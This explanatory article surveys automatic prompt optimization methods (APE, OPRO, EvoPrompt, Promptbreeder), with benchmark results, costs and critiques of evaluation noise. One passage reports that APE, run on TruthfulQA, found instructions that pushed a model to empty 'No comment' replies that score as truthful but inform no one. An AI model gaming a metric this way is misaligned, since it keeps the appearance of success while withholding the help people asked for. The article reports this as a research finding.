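# Language models that evolve their own prompts: Promptbreeder, OPRO, DSPy and the question of self-improvement

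## What does it mean for a language model to improve its own prompts?

Automatic prompt optimization uses software, usually a language model, to find instructions that make a language model do a task well. A language model is a neural network that takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and generates what is likely to follow. Besides the question, a prompt usually contains a task prompt, which is an instruction reused across questions, such as "Let's think step by step." It sometimes also contains a few worked examples, called demonstrations.

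For some years people wrote task prompts by hand, through trial and error, a practice known as prompt engineering. Then researchers began to give this work to the models. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a model propose instructions and kept whichever scored best. A year later, two groups at Google DeepMind extended this method. OPRO, described in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the model earlier instructions together with their scores. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) also has the model rewrite the instructions it follows when rewriting prompts.

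A language model's behaviour depends on the text it is given and on its weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning, the older way to adapt a model to a task, changes the weights, while prompt optimization changes only the text. A better prompt therefore brings out an ability that the weights already support, a process researchers call elicitation.

### Why the wording matters

Sensible phrasings of the same instruction can differ widely in how well they work, which leaves room for optimization. Yang and colleagues found this on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. They used PaLM 2-L, a 2023 Google model, and put the instruction at the start of the model's answer. The model got 71.8% of the test questions right with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together." A blend of the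 two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored lower than either, at 49.4%. The weights were identical in all three runs, and few people would have predicted this ranking.

This PaLM 2-L probably exaggerates the effect because it was a pre-trained model that had not been trained to follow instructions. It scored 34.0% with no instruction, and the step-by-step sentence raised its score by almost 38 points. The same sentence raised the score of text-bison, an instruction-trained model of the same family, by less than 8 points (from 56.8% to 64.4%). The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the sentence came before the question for text-bison but not for PaLM 2-L.

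Which wording works better also depends on the model. Zhou and colleagues found a longer sentence, beginning "Let's work this out in a step by step way", that beat "Let's think step by step." by 43.0% to 40.7% on GSM8K with OpenAI's InstructGPT. With PaLM 2-L, the longer sentence scored 58.8% and the shorter one 71.8%.

Those models are old, and researchers disagree about whether newer ones are still so sensitive to their prompts. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples, trying thirty of them. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, varied by 18 to 29 points on three small open models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama was no steadier than the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o scored from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an "@", but its average over all thirty was 69.3%,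 so the worst case was far from typical.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the variation in accuracy between prompts comes from how answers are scored. Many benchmarks match an answer against a fixed pattern or use the probability the model gives to each option, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can count as wrong. With this kind of scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across twelve phrasings of a multiple-choice science test. When a second language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Human markers largely agreed with the second model's judgments.

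This is good evidence that averages are steadier than people had thought, but weaker evidence about single answers. In the same human check, all twelve phrasings got the same verdict on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one phrasing changed the result. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, reports something similar for four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from how a phrasing interacted with the particular example, and one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst throughout. Rewording the question has a similar effect. According to *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of the factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark correctly as written, but only 25.0% correctly under every paraphrase. Some of that drop would occur even if the wording stayed the same, since it is harder to be right several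 times in a row than once.

The dispute over grading matters in practice for prompt optimization. A new instruction can raise a score because it helps the model reason better, or merely because it gets the model to put its answers in the format the grading program expects. The score alone does not show which of these happened.

### The problem, stated formally

Let $p$ be a task prompt, $x$ a question, $y$ the reference answer and $M(p,x)$ the output of the model when it receives both prompt and question. A scoring rule $\mu$ compares the output with the reference and returns a number between 0 and 1. The aim is to find

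$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T}\big[\mu(M(p,x),\,y)\big]\quad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts.}$$

The goal is to choose the prompt with the highest expected score over the task distribution $T$, which covers all the questions of this kind that the system might receive, weighted by how often it receives them. A rollout is one run of the system on one question, followed by scoring. The budget $B$ comes from *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which states the problem for whole systems with several prompts and also allows changes to the weights. The version here is the simple case of one prompt and frozen weights.

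The budget matters because evaluating a prompt requires rollouts. Yang and colleagues scored each candidate on 3.5% of the GSM8K training questions, or about 260 rollouts. Scoring fifty candidates this way takes about 13,000 rollouts.

Machine learning usually solves such problems with gradients. A gradient shows how much the score would rise or fall if each adjustable number in a system changed slightly, and training makes many of these small changes. This is difficult with prompts because words are discrete, so there is no point halfway between "together" and "step by step" to move to. Computing a gradient also requires access to the model's internals, while most commercial models are available only through an API, a service that accepts text and returns text. Zhou and colleagues gave this limited access as a reason for their method, along with the growing amount of computation needed to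 obtain gradients for large models.

"Soft prompts", described in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), get around the first obstacle. They are strings of numbers placed before the input, where words would be, and they can be tuned with gradients. But tuning them requires access to the model's internals, and nobody can read them as sentences. With text prompts and an API, the optimizer can only submit a prompt, get its score and try another, which is called black-box optimization.

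Nobody can compute the expectation in the formula either, because $T$ includes questions that no one has collected, so researchers estimate it with an average over a sample. They divide the sample into parts because a prompt chosen for its high score on a set of questions may just have been lucky on them. A prompt whose true accuracy is 70% will score between about 57% and 83% on fifty questions 95% of the time. If researchers test a hundred such prompts and keep the one with the highest score, that score will be well above 70% purely by chance.

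The questions in a training set supply the optimizer with examples and with the scores that guide its search. Researchers use a validation set, if there is one, to choose among the finalists. They use the test set only at the end, to get the score they report. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, rewrite prompts using one part of the training data, rank candidates on another and report results on held-out questions.

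Smaller benchmarks leave less room for this. BIG-Bench Hard, the other benchmark that recurs in this literature, is a suite of 23 difficult tasks, from symbolic manipulation to commonsense reasoning, with at most 250 examples each. Yang and colleagues used a fifth of each task's examples, about fifty questions, to optimize the prompt and the rest to test it.

### Propose, score, select

Zhou and colleagues called their method Automatic Prompt Engineer, or APE, and most later methods keep its outline. APE starts with a few inputs and their correct outputs. For forming plurals, the pairs might be "cat" with "cats" and "box" with "boxes". APE shows these pairs to a language model and has it fill in the instruction that would explain them. It repeats this step, fifty times by default, to collect different guesses.

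The program then puts each candidate prompt in front of training questions and scores it by the share the target model answers correctly. To save model runs, it first tests all the candidates on a small batch of questions and moves only those above a threshold to a fresh batch, repeating this until a few remain to be scored on the whole training set. It returns the prompt with the highest score. Optionally, the model writes variants of the remaining candidates that keep their meaning, and the scoring starts again.

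The winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 simple language tasks when InstructGPT answered zero-shot (without demonstrations). The average over the middle half of the results was 0.810, against 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also matched or beat the default human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, the larger collection that includes BIG-Bench Hard.

The optional step is the one that could produce improvement that builds on itself, but it did little. Zhou and colleagues report that quality "seems to stabilize after three rounds". The pool improved from round to round, but the top instruction tended to stay the same. In a comparison on six tasks, repetition helped slightly where the first batch had fallen short of human prompts and made hardly any difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues left the step off by default.

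Most of APE's gain therefore came from generating many prompts and keeping the best, and very little came from refining those prompts further. These 2022 experiments used easy tasks and a model that is now long out of date, so they don't settle what repeated refinement can do in general. They did shape later work, however. Fernando and colleagues cite the plateau as the problem they wanted to solve, and they tried to solve it by keeping the pool of prompts diverse.

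### Three levels of rewriting

"A model improves its own prompts" can describe quite different arrangements. One example that can illustrate them is the sentence "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", which Fernando and colleagues used as their starting description of GSM8K.

At the first level, a person improves the prompt by hand. She tries it on some questions, notices that the model skips steps, adds "Show your working" and tries again.

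At the second level a model does the rewriting, and it needs an instruction for that too. This is the mutation prompt; one of those in Promptbreeder reads "Make a variant of the prompt." The program joins the mutation prompt $M$ to the task prompt $P$ and sends both to the model, whose output is the new task prompt:

$$P' = \mathrm{LLM}(M + P)$$

The plus sign means that one text follows the other. The output might be "Find the number that answers the problem and write it in digits." The program scores the old and new prompts on training questions and keeps the better one. The instruction "Make a variant of the prompt." stays as its author wrote it, however long this runs. APE's optional step works at this level, and so does OPRO, which uses a much longer text instead of the mutation prompt. The model that rewrites the prompt (the optimizer model) and the model that answers the questions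 (the target model) may be the same, and only then is the prompt the model's "own" in a strict sense.

At the third level the mutation prompt is open to change as well. The program puts a hyper-mutation prompt $H$ in front of it, for instance "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:", and the model returns a new mutation prompt:

$$M' = \mathrm{LLM}(H + M)$$

The new mutation prompt $M'$ might be "Rewrite the prompt so that it states exactly what form the answer should take." The program then applies $M'$ to the task prompt and scores the resulting task prompt. A mutation prompt isn't used to answer maths questions, so it has no score of its own and can be judged only by the task prompts it produces. Fernando and colleagues call such a process self-referential because it also changes some of the parts that make the changes.

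| | A person rewrites the task prompt | A model rewrites the task prompt | A model also rewrites the mutation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | changes | changes | changes |
| Mutation prompt | none | fixed | changes |
| Hyper-mutation prompt | none | none | fixed |
| Model weights | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Scoring rule | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| Surrounding code | fixed | fixed | fixed |

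The lower half of the table is the same in every column. People choose the scoring rule, and the search favors whatever prompts score well under it, even if they aren't useful. When Zhou and colleagues ran APE on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, some of its instructions achieved very high truthfulness by steering the model to replies like "No comment", which are never false but tell the reader nothing. They also measured how informative the answers were, so they could see the trade-off. A program that scored only truthfulness would have counted those instructions as a success, whether it worked at the second level or the third.

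The surrounding code controls how many prompts there are, which of them compete, and when a mutation happens. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that Promptbreeder adapts the content of the prompts but not "the prompting algorithm itself". That algorithm includes the instruction to summarize and improve a mutation prompt, which a person wrote and nothing in the process revises.

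## How does optimization by prompting (OPRO) find better instructions?

OPRO differs from APE mainly in that it gives the optimizer model a scored list of earlier instructions, with a request for one that would score higher. It doesn't specify how to turn the old instructions into a new one, so the model has to work out from the list what the better ones have in common.

### One step of the search

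At each step, the optimizer model's entire input is a text called the meta-prompt. In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, it opens with the twenty best instructions so far, listed from lowest to highest score, with scores rounded to whole numbers. Early in a run, the list might contain "Let's figure it out!" with a score of 61 and "Let's solve the problem." with 63. Three random training questions follow, with their correct answers and a placeholder where the new instruction will go. The meta-prompt ends with a request for a text "different from the old ones" with "a score as high as possible".

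The placeholder matters because an instruction can go before the question, after it, or at the start of the answer. "Let's do the math!" makes sense as the start of an answer, while "Sort these words." belongs with the question. When GPT-3.5 Turbo proposed instructions for BIG-Bench Hard, it often wrote commands for a position where the text should have been the opening of an answer.

The program sends the same meta-prompt to the optimizer model eight times. It sets the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, to 1.0, so the eight replies usually differ. The target model then answers the same set of about 262 training questions under each new instruction, at temperature zero, and the program counts the correct answers. It adds the new instructions and their scores to the history, and includes the twenty highest-scoring instructions so far in the next meta-prompt. By default,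 the program repeats this for 200 steps.

Since the weights stay frozen, the optimizer model's only information about earlier steps is in those twenty lines of text. This explains why, as Yang and colleagues noticed, the average quality of the proposals often rises sharply several steps after a much better instruction turns up. The optimizer model writes variations on the new instruction, and all eight proposals tend to be good only after these variations have gradually displaced the weaker entries in the list.

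### The published run

In the best-known run, pre-trained PaLM 2-L answered the questions and an instruction-trained version, PaLM 2-L-IT, proposed the instructions. The starting instruction, "Let's solve the problem", got 60.5% of the training questions right. Step 2 produced "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together." (63.2%), step 4 "Let's break it down!" (71.3%), and step 6 "Let's do the math!" (78.2%). Step 107 produced "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which scored 80.2% on the test set and beat the standard phrases on two other sets of maths problems.

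Most of the improvement came early. The starting instruction scored 60.8% on the test set and "Let's do the math!" scored 76.3%, so the first six steps gained 15.5 points and the next hundred added 3.9. Noise probably made late progress harder. A score near 78% on 262 questions has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the program could not reliably rank instructions that were all fairly good.

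A full run is expensive:

$$200\ \text{steps}\times 8\ \text{instructions}\times 262\ \text{questions}\approx 419{,}000\ \text{rollouts}$$

The optimizer model adds another 1,600 calls. The first six steps took about 12,600 rollouts, or 3% of the total. That total is an upper limit, because the optimizer model sometimes repeats an old instruction even when asked for a new one. *promptolution* (2025), a software library that includes OPRO, stores the score of each prompt it tests so that it doesn't have to test the same prompt again.

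Researchers who use OPRO as a baseline often run it at a smaller scale. *ORPP* (2025) ran ten rounds of eight prompts on 200 questions, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. That may be enough, judging by the published OPRO run. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) scored prompts on only ten random questions per step to save money. With ten questions, a score can change only in increments of ten points, and using a new sample at each step makes old and new scores hard to compare. This makes the history in the meta-prompt much less useful.

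### Results by target model

The gain depended heavily on which model answered the questions. For each pair of models, Yang and colleagues report the instruction with the highest score on the GSM8K test set:

| Source of the instruction | PaLM 2-L answers (%) | text-bison answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| "Let's think step by step." | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| APE's longer sentence | 58.8 | 65.6 |
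| OPRO, PaLM 2-L-IT proposes | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| OPRO, the target model itself proposes | 79.9 | 68.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-3.5 Turbo proposes | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| OPRO, GPT-4 proposes | 74.5 | 62.7 |

Picking each winner by its test score slightly inflates OPRO's results, but PaLM 2-L's gain of 8.4 points over "Let's think step by step." is too large to be luck on 1,319 questions. For text-bison, the best instruction OPRO found was "Let's work through this problem step-by-step:", placed after the question. It beat APE's sentence by 2.9 points, which could be largely luck, and two of the four optimizer models found nothing as good as APE's sentence. The instruction-trained text-bison probably had less to gain because it already tended to work through maths questions.

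In some runs the target model also wrote the proposals, so it was improving its own prompts in the strict sense. This worked about as well as using a different model as the optimizer. PaLM 2-L started from an empty instruction and "The answer is", which scored 32.2% and 33.3% on the training questions. By step 13 it had produced "Let's do it:" (75.1%), and its best instruction on the test set was "Break this down." GPT-4 was by most measures the strongest model of the group, but it found the weakest instruction for both targets. In *Revisiting OPRO*, Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr found limited benefit with models such as Mistral 7B, which suggests that small models are poor optimizers.

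On BIG-Bench Hard, OPRO searched for a separate instruction for each task. Yang and colleagues report that these instructions beat "Let's think step by step." by more than 5 points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L and on 15 with text-bison. But these counts include the fifth of the questions used to guide the search, where scores were often much higher than on the test questions. On the test questions alone, the instructions won by that margin on 17 tasks with PaLM 2-L and only 10 with text-bison. The median gain on those questions was 13 points for PaLM 2-L and 4.5 for text-bison.

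Some of OPRO's biggest gains are due more to a poor baseline than to a good search. On a task that requires identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, text-bison scored 6.0% with "Let's think step by step." and 73.0% with OPRO's instruction, but it scored 68.5% with no instruction.

The search could also miss a good instruction that people already knew. One task describes seven people swapping objects and asks who ends up with what. With "Let's think step by step.", PaLM 2-L got 61.5% of the test questions right. Starting from an empty instruction, OPRO settled on one beginning "Claire has the blue ball, Gertrude has the black ball", which scored 16.5%, worse than no instruction. Another run, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the optimizer and started from "Let's solve the problem.", reached 63.5%. Because OPRO builds on the best instructions it has found, it can get stuck near a bad one, so the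 starting point can matter a great deal.

### Which parts of the meta-prompt matter

Yang and colleagues also changed the design one part at a time, running each version three times. They used GSM8K and a BIG-Bench Hard task that involves judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. PaLM 2-L proposed the instructions, and text-bison answered the questions.

Listing the old instructions from worst to best led to faster progress and better final scores than the reverse order or a random one. Yang and colleagues suspect that the optimizer model is influenced more by whatever is near the end of its prompt, which would explain why putting the best instructions there helps. Hiding the scores made the results worse. Without them, the model could still tell from the order which instructions were better, but not by how much.

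Sample questions also helped, because without them the optimizer model had little information about the task. Ten worked no better than three, perhaps because the extra questions reduced the influence of the history. Replacing random questions with ones answered incorrectly under earlier instructions made little difference.

Temperature controls the balance between refining good instructions and trying new ones. At 0 and 0.5, the optimizer model often got stuck on one instruction for tens of steps. At 1.5 and 2.0, it often made no use of the history, and scores did not rise steadily. A temperature of 1.0 worked best. When the total number of prompts stayed the same, eight proposals per step worked best.

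This is a crude way to steer a search, but *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026) points out that OPRO has no other control over the balance. It also cites work by Huang and colleagues in which changing the order of the prompt made models swing between guessing almost at random and sticking greedily to what had worked. The effect of order is therefore probably not specific to PaLM 2-L.

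APE got most of its gain from writing many prompts and keeping the best, and the same could have been true of OPRO. To test this, Yang and colleagues had PaLM 2-L-IT write fifty instructions in a single step. The meta-prompt included the sample questions and the usual request, but the only past instruction it included was the starting one. On GSM8K, none of the fifty beat "Let's solve the problem." OPRO's ordinary search had tested fewer than fifty instructions when it found "Let's do the math!", which brought a gain of more than 15 points on the test set.

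This is good evidence that the feedback helped on GSM8K. It doesn't show that OPRO would beat a large one-off batch from APE, since a model that sees only one past instruction may write fifty close variants of it. The evidence is weaker on the other task, the sport sentences. The best of the fifty instructions scored 80.0% on the test questions and one from OPRO's fourth step scored 84.5%, but with only about 200 questions, that gap could be due to chance.

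### Where the method breaks

OPRO can search for things other than instructions. Yang and colleagues tested it on two classic mathematical problems whose best answers they could compute. Knowing those answers makes it easier to see how the models search and where they fail.

One test of OPRO was linear regression, finding the slope $w$ and intercept $b$ of the straight line that best fits a set of points. The optimizer model received only earlier pairs of $w$ and $b$ with their errors, and had to propose a pair with a lower error. Each run started from five random pairs, with both values between 10 and 20. When the true values were $w=15$ and $b=14$, GPT-4 needed an average of 4 steps and 17 different pairs to find them. When they were $w=36$ and $b=-1$, far outside the starting range, it needed an average of 50 steps and 116 pairs.

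GPT-4 was good at continuing a trend. If the error fell from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), it was likely to try (8, 4). That habit can lead a search into a trap, as it did with the Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimizers:

$$f(x,y)=(20-x)^2+(y-x^2)^2$$

The lowest value is 0, at $x=20$ and $y=400$. From a starting point such as (15, 15), shrinking both numbers to 0 lowers the value from 44,125 to 400, and the search often got stuck around there. To go lower, $y$ has to rise with the square of $x$. For example, (5, 25) gives 225, while (5, 5) gives 625. The optimizer models had trouble following this narrow curved valley back towards the minimum.

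The other test was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 round trips, and GPT-4 found the shortest in all five test cases, in fewer than ten steps on average. It solved four of the five cases with 15 cities, two with 20 and none with 50. The number of round trips through 50 cities has 63 digits. GPT-4's 50-city routes were on average 11.0% longer than the best possible. Farthest insertion, a simple rule that adds one city at a time wherever it lengthens the route least, produced routes that were 9.8% longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's routes were more than twice as long as the best ones.

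Yang and colleagues did not intend OPRO to compete with specialised solvers, and the models they tested date from 2023, but more recent work still treats the limits as an open problem. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) finds that language models used as optimizers do relatively well on problems expressed in language or symbols and poorly on continuous numerical ones. *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026) separates failures to grasp a problem's structure from mistakes in carrying out the search. OPRO seems to have both problems. Getting stuck in the valley looks like a failure to grasp the structure, and the optimizer models also made mistakes such as inventing a function's value instead of calculating it.

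Prompts are probably easier to optimize than long routes because the search doesn't need to find the single best prompt. "Break this down." and "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." are worded very differently, but PaLM 2-L scored about the same with both.

### EvoPrompt: crossover and mutation in words

OPRO lets the model decide how to use the old prompts. *EvoPrompt* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead uses explicit rules from evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions, combine and alter them, and retain the best. These algorithms ordinarily swap and change pieces of a string without regard to meaning, which would soon turn a sentence into nonsense. EvoPrompt has a language model combine the prompts so that the results stay readable.

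Its genetic version keeps ten prompts and picks two parents at a time. The chance of picking prompt $i$ is proportional to its score $s_i$:

$$P(i)=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A prompt that scores 75% is one and a half times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 50%. The program gives the model a fixed instruction, with a worked example, to cross the two parents and then mutate the result. Crossing "Let's think step by step." with "Solve the problem and give a number." might produce "Solve the problem step by step and give a number." Mutation might turn that into "Work through the problem in stages and finish with a number." Once the model has produced ten offspring, the program keeps the best ten of the twenty prompts.

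The other version of EvoPrompt imitates differential evolution, a method for numerical problems. Differential evolution builds a new candidate $y=a+F(b-c)$ by scaling the difference between two solutions $b$ and $c$ by $F$ and adding it to a third solution $a$. In EvoPrompt, the model finds the parts where two random prompts differ, rewrites only those parts, and works them into the best prompt so far. It then crosses the result with another prompt, and the new prompt replaces that one only if it scores higher. The rationale is that wording shared by two surviving prompts probably helps and should be kept. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, accuracy averaged 75.6% when the model rewrote only the differing parts and 69.9% when it could change everything.

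Guo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the prompts and tested them on several models, including Alpaca-7B, a small open model. Across seven classification tasks, Alpaca averaged 71.1% with hand-written instructions, 73.8% with APE, 76.3% with the genetic version and 77.1% with differential evolution. About three-fifths of differential evolution's gain over the hand-written instructions came from the task on subjective sentences, where the hand-written instruction had done no better than chance. On BIG-Bench Hard, where GPT-3.5 also answered the questions, the average rose from 71.5% with "Let's think step by step." to 74.2% with the genetic version and 75.0% with differential evolution. Each version was run only once on that benchmark.

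With ten prompts, ten rounds and 200 scoring questions, EvoPrompt needs about 20,100 model calls. That is a twentieth of a full OPRO run, but still not trivial. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of optimizing for one task at roughly $34 with GPT-4.1 and $300 with Claude Opus 4.

Yang and colleagues compared OPRO with EvoPrompt and found OPRO clearly better. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the optimizer and PaLM 2-L answering GSM8K questions, OPRO improved steadily while both versions of EvoPrompt made the prompts worse. They attributed EvoPrompt's failure to its instructions, which include no sample questions to show the optimizer what task the prompts are for. When they switched to the sport sentences and started from prompts that named the task, the differential evolution version of EvoPrompt did find improvements, though less steadily than OPRO.

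That explanation is plausible, but OPRO's own developers ran the comparison, and the set-up favored their method. They started the GSM8K runs from two generic sentences, "Let's solve the problem." and "Here is the answer.", which gave EvoPrompt very little to recombine. Guo and colleagues designed EvoPrompt to start from ten prompts, including good ones written by people. EvoPrompt can also work on GSM8K. In tests by Zehle and colleagues, a prompt from its genetic version scored 53.8% with Llama-3.3-70B, against 43.8% for an unoptimized prompt. They counted only exact matches with the reference answer, so some of that gain may come from better-formatted answers.

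In all these EvoPrompt runs, the human-written instructions for crossing and mutating prompts stayed fixed. *Bandit-Based Prompt Design Strategy Selection Improves Prompt Optimizers* (2025) relaxed this slightly by having software choose among eleven prompt-writing strategies during the search. Both versions of EvoPrompt improved, but the eleven strategies did not change.

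## How does Promptbreeder evolve both prompts and the instructions that change them?

Each member of Promptbreeder's population has its own mutation prompt, which contains the instructions the model follows to produce a new prompt. The program copies the mutation prompt along with the task prompts and sometimes has the model rewrite it. In OPRO and EvoPrompt, people write these instructions, which stay the same throughout the search.

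### What evolves

Fernando and colleagues call each member of the population a unit of evolution. A unit contains two task prompts, one mutation prompt and, in few-shot runs, two or three worked answers. There are two task prompts because the model answers each question in two calls, as in Plan-and-Solve, an earlier hand-written method. In the first call, the model receives the question and the first task prompt and writes out its working. In the second, it receives that working, the second task prompt and a fixed phrase. For GSM8K the phrase is "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number.

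Promptbreeder combines the rule for rewriting task prompts, $P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M+P)$, with the rule for rewriting mutation prompts, $M'=\mathrm{LLM}(H+M)$. Whenever the program makes a new mutation prompt, it applies it to the unit's task prompt straight away, so the full change takes two calls:

$$P'=\mathrm{LLM}(M'+P)=\mathrm{LLM}\big(\mathrm{LLM}(H+M)+P\big)$$

If the new task prompt does well, its unit wins more often and the program copies $M'$ along with the prompt, but both soon disappear if the prompt does badly.

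### Filling the population

A run starts from a one-sentence description of the problem and two lists that Fernando and colleagues wrote by hand. One list has 56 mutation prompts, some of them odd, such as "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!" The other has 39 "thinking styles", which are general ways to approach a problem, such as "How can I simplify the problem so that it is easier to solve?"

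For each initial task prompt, the program picks one entry at random from each list, which allows 2,184 combinations. It might join "Let's think step by step." to "Make a variant of the prompt." and then add the label "INSTRUCTION:", the problem description and a second label, "INSTRUCTION MUTANT:". PaLM 2-L continued whatever text it received, so the labels were added because a new instruction would naturally follow the second one.

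The first prompts for GSM8K varied widely and included "Draw a diagram representing the problem." and "Do NOT use words to write your answer." Another was an instruction to explain why "systemic or structural issues" were not the cause. That idea came from a thinking style meant for social problems.

The model can also write the lists. The program asks it for ten ideas that would help with tasks like this one, then for ten more on each of those ideas, and so on for three levels. Fernando and colleagues still advise users to put as much of their own knowledge of the subject into the lists as they can.

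### One tournament

The program draws two of the 50 units at random and scores each on its own random batch of 100 training questions. Suppose the unit with "Draw a diagram representing the problem." gets 61 right and another gets 68. The program replaces the first unit with a changed copy of the second. It doesn't score the copy until a later tournament, so a harmful change can stay in the population for a while. EvoPrompt's genetic version, by contrast, scores all the offspring before deciding which prompts to keep.

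Pairing off all 50 units makes one generation, with 25 tournaments and 50 evaluations. Runs typically lasted 20 to 30 generations.

A batch of 100 questions gives a rough score. If one unit would get 82% of all the questions right and its opponent 78%, the weaker unit still scores higher about one time in five. OPRO reduces this problem by using the same 262 or so questions throughout a run. Fernando and colleagues considered a small fixed set and agreed it would make the scores less noisy, but thought it might favor prompts that suited only those questions.

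At the end, Promptbreeder took the unit with the highest training score from the whole run and measured it on the test set. Because this unit was chosen by comparing a thousand noisy scores, it may not have been the best one in the run.

### The operators

The program changes the copy with one of several operators. Fernando and colleagues count nine, in five classes, and say the program picks among them uniformly at random. But they describe ten, and two of these, crossover and context shuffling, run on their own schedule, so the random choice seems to be among the other eight.

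| Class | Operator | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct mutation | Zero-order prompt generation | The problem description and a request for hints |
| Direct mutation | First-order prompt generation | The unit's mutation prompt and task prompt |
| Estimation of distribution | Plain list | The population's task prompts in random order |
| Estimation of distribution | Rank and index | The same prompts from worst to best, under a false heading |
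| Estimation of distribution | Lineage | Past winners among the unit's ancestors |
| Hyper-mutation | Zero-order | The problem description and a thinking style |
| Hyper-mutation | First-order | The hyper-mutation prompt and the unit's mutation prompt |
| Lamarckian mutation | Working out to task prompt | Worked answers that ended correctly |
| Crossover and shuffling | Prompt crossover | A task prompt from another unit |
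| Crossover and shuffling | Context shuffling | New worked answers |

First-order prompt generation is the ordinary case. A typical mutation prompt begins "Say that instruction again in another way", forbids the original words and ends "there's a good chap". The zero-order operator ignores the existing task prompts. It gives the model the problem description followed by "A list of 100 hints:" and takes the first hint as the new task prompt. This lets the search return to the original task if the population has drifted from it.

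The estimation-of-distribution operators show the model many prompts at once so that it can pick up what they have in common. In the plain version, the model continues a numbered list of the population's task prompts. The lineage operator lists only the unit's ancestors that were once the best in the whole population, oldest first, under the heading "GENOTYPES FOUND IN ASCENDING ORDER OF QUALITY". This list resembles OPRO's history of past instructions, but without the scores.

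Promptbreeder has two hyper-mutation operators. The first-order operator has the model summarize and improve the unit's mutation prompt. The zero-order operator discards that prompt and has the model write a new one from the problem description and a random thinking style. Fernando and colleagues report that removing these operators usually lowered the population's average score.

A mutation prompt's survival depends only weakly on its quality. The zero-order hints, the plain list, the lineage operator and the Lamarckian operator don't use the unit's mutation prompt, so a poor one can spread because one of these operators produced a good task prompt in the same unit.

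The Lamarckian operator turns successful worked answers back into a task prompt. It is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, the naturalist who held that parents pass on traits they acquire during life, and the worked answers correspond to those acquired traits. The model receives the answers, introduced by "I gave a friend an instruction and some advice", and completes "The instruction was:".

The published example of this shows two weaknesses. The worked answers already contain the task prompt that produced them, a four-point list beginning "Read carefully", and the instruction generated from them is largely a copy of that list. The operator also treats any working that ends in the right letter as good. One of the example's two answers claims that $89-9a$ equals $9a-89$, which is false for every whole number $a$, and then chooses option B.

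After any of these changes, the program has a 10% chance of replacing the task prompt with one from another unit, favoring units with high scores. This is cruder than crossover in EvoPrompt, where the model blends two parents into one text. Mutation prompts never cross between units. In few-shot runs, the program also collects worked answers that reached the correct result and uses them as demonstrations. When a unit's list of demonstrations is full, a new answer replaces a random old one, and there is a 10% chance of redrawing the whole list.

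### Scores and a false heading

None of the operators gives the model the scores. In early experiments, Fernando and colleagues found that the model "did not understand these fitness values" and tended to copy entries from the list. They tested this with hand-written prompts and invented scores. Reversing the scores did not change which prompts the model's new ones resembled, which suggests that the model was not using the scores.

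Reversing the list did change the output when the heading explained that the list ran from worst to best, but the new prompts were then too similar to the last few entries. To avoid this, the rank-and-index operator misstates the order. It lists the prompts from worst to best under the heading "A List of Responses in descending order of score." If there are twelve prompts, the heading continues "(13) is the best response. It resembles (12) more than it does (1)", where 13 is the prompt the model is about to write. The contradiction led to more varied prompts, which would have been hard to predict from the wording. Fernando and colleagues warn that other models may behave differently and recommend repeating the tests for each one.

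OPRO's results suggest the opposite. Yang and colleagues also used PaLM 2-L to propose instructions, and their search did worse without the scores. The two findings may be compatible because the tests differed. OPRO gives the scores as whole numbers, adds sample questions and asks outright for an instruction with a higher score. Fernando and colleagues scaled the scores so that the best was 1, and looked only at how similar the new prompts were to the best one, not at how well they worked. They also cite work by Mirchandani and colleagues that found models could use such values. So Fernando and colleagues' result is better evidence about one way of presenting scores than about what the model could do with them.

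Both methods put the best prompts last, where they seem to influence the model most, but only Promptbreeder adds a false heading to limit copying.

### Keeping the prompts different

Several features of Promptbreeder keep the prompts varied, to avoid the plateau that APE reached. Before showing the model a list of prompts, the program removes near-duplicates. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers with BERT, an older language model, and compares two such lists $u$ and $v$ by their cosine similarity:

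$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

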